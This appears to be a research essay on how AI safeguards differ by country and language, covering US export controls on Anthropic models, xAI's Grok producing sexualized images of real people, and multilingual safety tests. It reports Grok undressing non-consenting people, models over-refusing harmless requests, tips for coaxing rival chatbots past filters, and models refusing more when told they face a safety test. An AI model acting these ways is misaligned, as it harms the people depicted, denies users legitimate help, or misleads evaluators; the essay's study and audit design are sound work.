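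The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. At first, only the selected American organizations had access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic discussed access for its foreign partners with the US government.

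### What the order meant outside the US

For most foreign users, the shutdown was an inconvenience. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that other models could do most of the same work and that few European public services depended on American models yet. The shutdown was a bigger problem for organizations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, because they had fewer substitutes. Even before the order, the EU got access to a Mythos model about two months after the first American organizations did.

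Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks. AI Frontiers replied that defenders need such models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. Both arguments have some merit, but their relative strength depends on the model. Fable 5 was open to anyone, while only vetted defenders had Mythos 5, so blocking Mythos 5 hurt defenders more and stopped fewer attackers than blocking Fable 5 did.

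Foreign governments had little say over the US export controls on Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but when Downing Street asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also had to negotiate with Washington rather than with Anthropic. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

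*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. A commentary from the privacy association IAPP disagreed, arguing that the government was probably trying to deal with a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This explanation fits the first two weeks well, since the models were as unavailable in the US as in France. It fits the return of Mythos 5 less well, because the government restored access for Americans before their allies.

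The settlement also favoured the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, which can reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It made no such promises to other governments in the same announcement. Unlike the European Commission, India cannot demand access, so it depends on what Anthropic chooses to offer.

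To satisfy the US government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which affected users in every country in the same way. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. An American order therefore gave a programmer in Bengaluru both the extra protection and the extra interruptions, much as the Brussels effect would spread a European rule.

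The government influenced OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners in late June. It has since released the model much more widely, including to business customers who use its processing in the UAE.

### The five questions applied to four cases

The table applies the five questions for telling localization from regulatory arbitrage to one case of each kind.

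| Question | Llama 4 licence | Form for objecting to training | Gemini's election limits | Export order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does protection go up or down? | Neither; Europeans can still use products built on the model | Up in Europe | Fewer false answers, but less information | Harder for attackers, but also for defenders |
| Does the company document a local reason? | Only "regulatory uncertainties" | European law, not a local risk | Yes, the coming election | Yes, the order |
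| Did the change follow a regulator's action? | Partly; EU regulators had challenged Meta's use of personal data | Yes, the Garante's order | Google planned it before the minister complained and announced it for India afterwards | Yes, within hours |
| Does it exceed what the law requires? | No law required the exclusion | Not in Europe | Yes | Yes; Anthropic also cut off Americans |
| Does the same risk exist where the protection is missing? | Nothing is missing | Yes | Yes, wherever people vote | Yes, in rival models |

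The objection form fits regulatory arbitrage best because OpenAI already had the form, people elsewhere faced the same privacy risk, and its availability followed a legal border. Handling objections from the whole world would take more staff than showing a prompt. That makes OpenAI's choice easier to understand, but it does not reduce the risk to someone in India whose old forum posts are in the training data.

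Gemini's limits are closer to localization, because Google introduced them in response to a real event and used them in more than one country. It is unclear from Google's public statements whether it would have applied them as broadly in India without a minister's threat.

The Llama licence is neither localization nor arbitrage, since it changes who may build products and not how well the products protect people.

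The export order is only partly a case of compelled variation. Anthropic had to block foreigners, but it chose to block Americans too because it could not tell them apart. Access to Fable 5 returned to normal when the order ended, but the new classifier and the promises to the US government stayed in place.

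## How xAI changed Grok's image tools country by country

xAI offers its chatbot Grok in a separate app, on a website and inside X, the social network it bought in 2025. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, most of them women. Grok replied in public, so anyone on X could see the altered picture. Governments in Asia, Europe and the Americas reacted to the same product within a few weeks, which makes it possible to compare what each of them achieved.

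xAI had already signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. But the chapter's four compulsory risks do not include sexualized images, and xAI's own safety framework concentrates on catastrophes.

### How many images Grok made

The most thorough estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the eleven days from 29 December. From that sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualized, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

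Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. It implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. The center also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so some of the 3 million images may show invented people or people who had consented.

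Reports also often cite a figure of 6,700 sexual images made by Grok, but they disagree about the period it covers. Agerpres (2026), citing CNN, gives it as the total between 5 and 6 January, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives it as the total for a 24-hour period in late December. The figure comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, whose count Bloomberg reported as 6,700 an hour on 5 and 6 January. The hourly rate is much closer to the center's estimate of 3 million images in eleven days, or about 11,000 an hour.

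### From a paywall to a geoblock

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account. It argued that this would help it hold people accountable for breaking the law or its rules. The change may deter some people, but a subscriber could still generate an image of a colleague undressed. A spokesperson for the British prime minister objected that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

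X announced stronger measures late on 14 January. Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) merged two of them in its opening sentence, as many reports did. The statement, which DW quotes, keeps them apart:

- **Editing photographs.** The Grok account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to all users in all countries.
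- **Generating new images.** X would geoblock images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Elsewhere users could go on making them.

The Record called the combination confusing. The worldwide rule mainly protects private people, while the geoblock mainly protects celebrities. Someone who wants to undress a neighbour in an image has to supply a photograph, because Grok can't reproduce her face without one. For a film star, a name may be enough, because image models learn famous faces from their training data.

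xAI did not identify the jurisdictions, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). X also worded both measures narrowly. The rule on editing covered "the Grok account", and the geoblock covered that account and "Grok in X". Neither mentioned the separate app or the website.

### What journalists could still do

On 15 January, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a button on X, and on the Grok website and app. The Washington Times (2026) also found that the button on X worked for free users that afternoon. These results contradict X's claim that only subscribers could edit images. They are weaker evidence about whether users could still undress people in photos, because the tool might have allowed other edits but blocked requests to put a real person in a bikini.

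The Associated Press also obtained pictures of people in bikinis using a free account in California. X did not publish its list of geoblocked jurisdictions, so outsiders could not tell whether the geoblock had failed or was never meant to cover California.

Reuters was able to generate sexualized images privately with Grok until 14 January, and found the next day that xAI seemed to have curbed this "at least in certain geographies". But that week Guardian reporters used the separate Grok app to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and were able to post the videos on X.

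Reuters published a larger test in February. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop small enough to be chance. Reuters noted that Grok's public account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations.

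xAI had therefore fixed the part of the problem that everyone could see. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. Some of them may have dated from before the new rules, but xAI had had five months to remove them.

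### What each government did

| Government | Legal tool | First formal step in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Threat to end X's safe harbour | 72-hour notice, 2 January | X deleted posts and accounts; no known fine |
| Indonesia | Blocking order | Block, 10 January | Access restored on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocking order | Block, 11 January | Access restored, 23 January |
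| UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation, 12 January | Still open; no findings or fine |
| California | State law on sexual deepfakes | Investigation, 14 January | Attorney general demanded a stop on 16 January; no known penalty |
| Brazil | Data protection and consumer law | Joint recommendation from three authorities, 20 January | Authorities found the response inadequate in February; no known fine |
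| EU | Digital Services Act | Investigation, 26 January | Still open; no fine over Grok |

India acted first, when its IT ministry told X to report within 72 hours on what it had done about the images. The ministry later extended the deadline. X admitted mistakes and, according to Indian officials, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, but these steps did not change the tool that made the images. India got this response within ten days, without any law on AI models.

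Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and both said pornographic material was unacceptable, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A block takes effect at once because the government does not have to prove a breach before imposing it. It also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for homework or translation. Both governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised more safeguards.

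Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation quickly but had not reached a provisional decision eleven months later. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened the formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It then had to gather evidence, and if it finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine.

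Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X fixed one fault when Ofcom raised it. The fault had let some accounts see pornography on X without proof of the owner's age. Ofcom says it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October, Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

British law also did not fully cover the separate Grok service, where the tests had found the most problems. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate that service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with each other on the service, if they come from a web search or if they are pornographic. The UK's privacy regulator opened its own case against X and xAI, partly to examine whether they had built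 adequate safeguards.

The European Commission's investigation started later and is broader. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network. X's published reports suggest that it did not. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them.

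The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department is supporting X's effort to annul that decision in court. A fine over Grok would probably meet the same resistance, so the Commission has reason to be careful and X has reason to wait.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

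The scandal showed that the EU's AI Act, as it stood in January, had no rule against making nude images of adults. European lawmakers were able to add a ban within months because the Digital Omnibus, which they could amend to include it, was already going through the Parliament. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The UK acted sooner against individuals, and since 6 February it has been a crime there to create or request such an image of someone without their consent.

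The European ban may not cover the most typical Grok picture, a woman in a bikini. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person in "sexually explicit activities". A bikini covers the intimate parts, and wearing one is not a sexually explicit activity. Regulators could read the ban broadly, but on a plain reading X's rule on editing photographs is stricter.

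Enforcement of the ban has hardly begun. A day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. These national gaps matter less for Grok because the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban against it.

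Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which distribute such apps, how they keep the apps from spreading. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule and would rather see it enforce the Digital Services Act, under which the Grok case has been open since January. However, that act deals with the spread of images on large platforms, while the ban also covers image generators that are not attached to a social network.

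### Whom a geoblock protects

A geoblock on generating images applies only to users in the blocked area, so users elsewhere can still make images that harm people inside it. For example, a man in a country with no relevant law could get Grok to make an image of a British actress in her underwear because the block doesn't apply there. If he posts it on X, her friends in London may see it, unless X also hides it from users in Britain.

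British law requires no more than that. Ofcom wrote in January that the Online Safety Act "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see", and that platforms can protect people in the UK without changing anything for users abroad. This is a reasonable limit on a national regulator's power, but it also means the Act does not stop platforms from showing the actress's picture to people outside her own country.

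Geoblocks work better for harms where the user is also the person at risk. If a country bans online betting to protect its residents from losing money, blocking users there protects the right people. But the person shown in a sexualized image can live on a different continent from the user who made it, so a block in one country doesn't protect its residents from users elsewhere. Users can also get around a geoblock with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

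Rachel Morrogh, chief executive of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, made a related complaint, calling X's restrictions "not enough", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026).

### Arbitrage, respect for local law or a global fix

The geoblock is close to a textbook case of regulatory arbitrage. xAI had already built the safeguard and could switch it on by location with little effort. The harm to the person pictured is the same wherever the user lives, and X described the boundary as a legal one.

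The best defence of xAI is that countries disagree about sexual images. If a company applied the strictest law everywhere, Indonesia's rules on pornography would limit what adults in Brazil can see. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made roughly this argument in January, when he wrote that Grok should allow topless images of imaginary adults, as American films do, and that this would vary with each country's law. Varying the rules this way for images of imaginary people is ordinary respect for local law, because those images have no victim.

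The argument is much weaker for images of real people, which were the subject of the geoblock. Some of these images deserve protection as satire, such as a cartoonish picture of a president in swimming trunks. But a company could allow satire through rules about consent, realism or public office, which are more relevant than the user's location to whether a picture is a joke or an attack.

By contrast, X applied its rule on editing photographs in every country, including those whose governments had done nothing. Public anger explains this better than convenience does, because X could have geoblocked editing as easily as it geoblocked generation, and it announced both measures in the same statement. The pictures of undressed private women had caused most of the outrage, and a promise to stop undressing them only in some countries would have caused more.

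It is impossible to say which government prompted the changes. X introduced the paywall on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, two days after India's extended deadline. It announced the stronger measures three days after Malaysia's block and on the same day that California opened its investigation. The European Commission had ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok, but opened its formal case only twelve days after the announcement, so this was not a Brussels effect. The pressure came from many governments at once, several of which had little or no AI law.

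The worldwide rule also protected people less than X's announcement suggested. Two weeks later, Grok undressed the British and American reporters in images.

A scandal this large is a poor guide to how companies usually behave. Grok published its images on a social network, where researchers could count them and victims could find them. xAI also owned the network, so regulators could use laws written for social media. If a private chatbot had made the same images, few people would have noticed, and Ofcom might have had no power to investigate.

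### Rules at other labs

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit non-consensual intimate content, and Google's generative AI policy prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery. Neither makes an exception for countries where such images are legal. xAI had much the same rule on paper before the scandal. Its acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, also without any exception by country.

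The products differed more, though tests of them conflict. When Reuters gave the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. But WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were swapping tips for getting ChatGPT and Gemini to put clothed women in bikinis, and its own simple prompts worked on both. These rivals' safeguards were imperfect too, but users had no reason to expect them to be weaker in some countries than in others. xAI had marketed Grok partly on a "spicy" mode for explicit content, so it had more to lose than its rivals by refusing requests everywhere.

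## Tests of model safety across languages and countries

xAI decided where Grok would make sexualized images. A model can also protect people unequally without any such decision, because its training data is mostly English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Telugu.

Three studies looked for safety gaps in Indian languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses prompts written about South Asian subjects such as caste and religion. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether models refuse more often when the prompt mentions a safety test.

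| Study | Models | Languages | Prompts | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | English and nine others, including Telugu | Up to 699 per language | An AI model, with people having the final say |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Ten, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and Llama 4 | Twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi | 500 per language | GPT-4o; people checked 5% |
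| Garg and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Sarvam-M | English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada | 399 per language, each under five conditions | An AI model; native speakers checked a sample |

### Harmful answers and refusals by language

In the joint test, an answer was acceptable if it was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes do not say which model got which score. Scores in other languages were usually a little below English but within about 10 to 15% of it. Japanese and Mandarin scored lower than English, as did languages with less text online, such as Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues call these findings indicative, partly because they rely on a single run per language.

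On requests involving private information, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The two models' averages also differed by 11 points, so the model people use can matter as much as the language they write in.

GPT-4o rated 18.7% of the answers in IndicSafe unsafe. The rate ranged from about 1% for Grok-3 to 50% for Qwen 1.5, a small, older model, with Claude Sonnet 4 at about 3% and GPT-4o Mini at 21%. Because the test covers only written answers, Grok-3's low rate reveals little about xAI's image tools. Models can also fail by refusing too much. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

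Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that every translation of a prompt got the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. Their claim that identical prompts get different safety judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes makes the problem sound worse than it is, because one differing translation is enough to count a prompt as inconsistent. If each of twelve translations independently had an 85% chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would match only 14% of the time (0.85^12). On the study's other measure, individual models were between 58% and 85% consistent across languages.

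The study's 200-token limit on answers may also have made some languages look worse. Models often need more tokens to write a sentence in Odia than in Hindi or English, so their Odia answers would have been cut off sooner. GPT-4o labelled 12.4% of answers "ambiguous", a category that included incomplete answers and was especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

Garg and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful requests in Indian languages and in English. Across four models, adding a note that the conversation was a safety evaluation raised refusals by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, to about the same level. This implies that without the note, the models refused roughly 4 points less often in the Indian languages. Some models, however, refused more often in an Indian language than in English. Gemma 3, for example, refused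 more than 90% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada even without the note.

The note's effect is a problem for all safety testing, because a model that refuses more when it can recognize a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Its results may also hide a gap between languages, as the note did here. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The note also increased refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

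### Why the Telugu results are uncertain

Using one AI model to grade another is cheap but less reliable in some languages. In the joint test, the AI grader disagreed with people on 15.0% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. These rates are as large as the safety gaps the institutes were trying to measure. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Garg and colleagues also found the lowest agreement in Telugu, where a native speaker rejected 68 of 320 labels, although 46 of those rejections concerned four prompts.

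Human graders make mistakes too, and only one graded the Telugu answers in the joint test. That grader found that one model gave more than 75% of its answers in English, and that many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. A model that gives harmless answers only because it does not understand dangerous requests may become less safe as its Telugu improves. Irrelevant answers can also cause harm, for instance to someone who asks how to treat a snakebite.

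### What Anthropic tests in Indian languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Hindi was the only Indian language tested. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, 99.53% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.34% of legitimate requests. Both figures combine all seven languages.

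A combined figure still limits how high the failure rate in Hindi can be. If each language had the same number of prompts and every failure was in Hindi, the Hindi rate would be seven times the overall 0.47%, or about 3.3%. Businesses can also use the model through Anthropic's programming interface, without the instructions that Claude.ai adds. The overall failure rate there was 5.33%, so the maximum for Hindi by the same calculation is about 37%. The true rate is probably far lower. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for an April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages.

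The difference between Claude.ai and the programming interface could affect more Indians than a gap in Hindi. If a start-up in Bengaluru builds an app on the model without adding its own safety instructions, all its users may get weaker protection, including those who write in English. Anthropic applies further safeguards in production that were not part of these tests, so the real difference should be smaller.

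Anthropic reports on knowledge in many more languages than on safety. The card gives Claude's average accuracy as 93.0% on a test of factual questions in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia, Punjabi and Telugu. It does not show whether Claude refuses harmful requests in Odia. The New Delhi promise on multilingual evaluation allows this imbalance. For Claude Opus 4.1, a minor update in 2025, Anthropic ran a shortened set of safety tests in English only.

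An Anthropic analysis covered by The Decoder found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and most cautious in English. In English it was also more likely to question assumptions and correct details, which could matter to someone with a false belief about a medicine.

### Who designs the tests

Telugu was the only Indian language in the joint test, and India did not take part. Singapore led the work with institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues studied the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by grading answers and later helped design tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a test of AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations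 Across Domains* (2026) describes that test, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages.

Who designs a test affects which harms it includes. Some of the Telugu prompts in the joint test were translated from Japanese by way of English, and one asked about the family of a man in Yokohama. Someone in Hyderabad is more likely to encounter a fraudster who wants their Aadhaar number, the identity number that most Indians have.

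Local law can also change the right answer to a test prompt. Canadian graders pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it did not test for a copyright violation there.

The most visible Indian work comes from universities. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, announced a public leaderboard, supported by Google Cloud, where people compare models on language, local context and safety. In July 2026 Shaastra, the institute's magazine, reported that the lab would soon release its own tests of safety and usefulness in the Indian context. According to the article, Western-built models might miss Indian fraud patterns or suspicious requests for Aadhaar details, for example. Any tests by India's AI Safety Institute are harder to find.

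### How to test for differences by country

A chatbot's safeguards can work better in one language than another without differing by country. A weakness in its Tamil safeguards affects Tamil speakers in London as well as in India. An Indian who writes in English gets the same answers as any other English speaker, unless the company uses different settings for India. Researchers have to keep the language the same and change the user's country to detect a regional safety setting.

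None of the studies above did this. Japan and Australia repeated parts of the joint test, but they were checking whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The journalists who tested Grok mainly wanted to know whether its safeguards worked at all.

To run an audit by location, testers in Delhi, Paris, São Paulo and Chicago could open new accounts of the same type with the same stated age. They would turn off memory and web search, which could introduce other differences. On the same day, they would send the same English prompts through the company's consumer app, because a regional setting is more likely to be there than in the model itself.

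Chatbots can give the same user different answers to the same question, so each tester should repeat every prompt several times. Each city also needs at least two testers. If the answers from two accounts in Delhi differ as much as answers from Delhi and Paris do, the cause may be chance or a trial the company is running on some users. Repeating the audit a month later would help distinguish a lasting difference from a staged launch.

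The graders should not know which city an answer came from. An answer about suicide should include a local helpline, which can reveal the city, so someone has to replace such details with a neutral marker before grading and check separately that the helpline is correct. The prompts should also look like ordinary requests, because a model may refuse more often in every city if they look like a test, which would hide differences between cities.

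Because every city gets the same prompts, researchers can compare the results prompt by prompt. Garg and colleagues did this for their test conditions with a standard method, McNemar's test. Suppose that 400 harmful prompts, with one graded result per city, produce these counts:

| | Refused in Delhi | Answered in Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in Paris | 350 | 25 |
| Answered in Paris | 5 | 20 |

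The chatbot refused 93.75% of the prompts in Paris and 88.75% in Delhi. Only the 30 prompts with different results help to show whether location matters. The chatbot refused 25 of these only in Paris and 5 only in Delhi. If location made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to be refused in either city, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 3,000 audits.

If a company had switched off a filter in India, the gap would probably be much larger than 5 points for one kind of request and close to zero for the rest. A small gap spread over many subjects would be harder to explain as a regional setting.

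Once testers find a difference, they can look for its trigger. A company might identify a user's country by internet address, country of registration, phone number or app store. Using an Indian account in Paris changes the address but not the registration. Writing "I live in Delhi" in the prompt tests whether the model itself answers differently depending on where users say they live. If that sentence changes the answers but a real move does not, the likely cause is the model's training.

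### When a gap becomes a choice

Most of this evidence suggests the gaps between languages are unintended. Garg and colleagues note that English often makes up more than 90% of training data. The joint test found gaps in Japanese and Mandarin, which have many speakers and plenty of text, and in one category English did worse than other languages. This pattern would be unlikely if companies were trying to save money where the law is weak. Garg and colleagues also found that the note about a safety test made Sarvam-M, a model adapted for Indian languages, refuse more often, so local development did not prevent the problem.

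IndicSafe fits this explanation less well because the companies' results differed so much. If one company's model gives unsafe answers to 3% of the prompts and another's to 21%, the second company could probably have done better. The study does not show whether that company knew about the problem, or whether it accepted worse results to make a smaller and cheaper model.

A company's decision to release a model it knows is less safe in some languages may be defensible. If a lab held back a model because it was slightly less safe in Odia, Odia speakers might use a worse one instead. The lab could release the model with a warning or an extra filter for Odia, which would be easier to defend than releasing it without disclosing the problem.

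Companies will find it increasingly difficult to claim that they did not know about differences in how their models perform across languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a 2026 paper by Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, tested seven AI agents in ten languages and found that all seven did worse in other languages than in English. The gap ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 points and did not close in larger models. The test measured how well agents complete tasks, so it is not evidence that they are less safe in those languages, but it suggests that companies cannot rely on larger models to remove the differences.

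Anthropic tests its models in Hindi before release, so it would presumably notice a serious safety gap in that language. It may not know of one in Odia, but that is a weak excuse, because a company that can test its model's knowledge in Odia can also test its refusals.

Leaving a known safety gap in one language is closer to neglect than to regulatory arbitrage, because it affects speakers of that language in every country. Fixing a gap in Polish after questions from the EU's AI Office, but leaving the same gap in Tamil, would look more like arbitrage.

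### How quickly the results age

Neither study is good evidence about the chatbots that Indians use in December 2026, because both tested older models. The joint test took place in February 2025, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute published the full report that June. By then Google had released Gemma 3, the successor to one of the two models tested. IndicSafe appeared in March 2026 and covers models from 2025 or earlier.

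The results remain valid for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, such as Gemma 2, because those copies stay the same. A hosted chatbot can behave differently after the company rewrites its instructions or filters. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the failure rate on harmful requests was about 90% lower with Claude.ai's instructions than without them.

Scores from different system cards are also hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% of harmful requests in 2025, while Fable 5.1 did so for 94.67% in 2026 when tested without Claude.ai's instructions. The 2025 test was only in English, and Anthropic has since changed the prompts. Some of the decline may still be real, because Fable 5.1 also scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on the same 2026 test.

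Garg and colleagues published their data, code and all 47,880 graded answers, so other researchers can run the same test on newer models.
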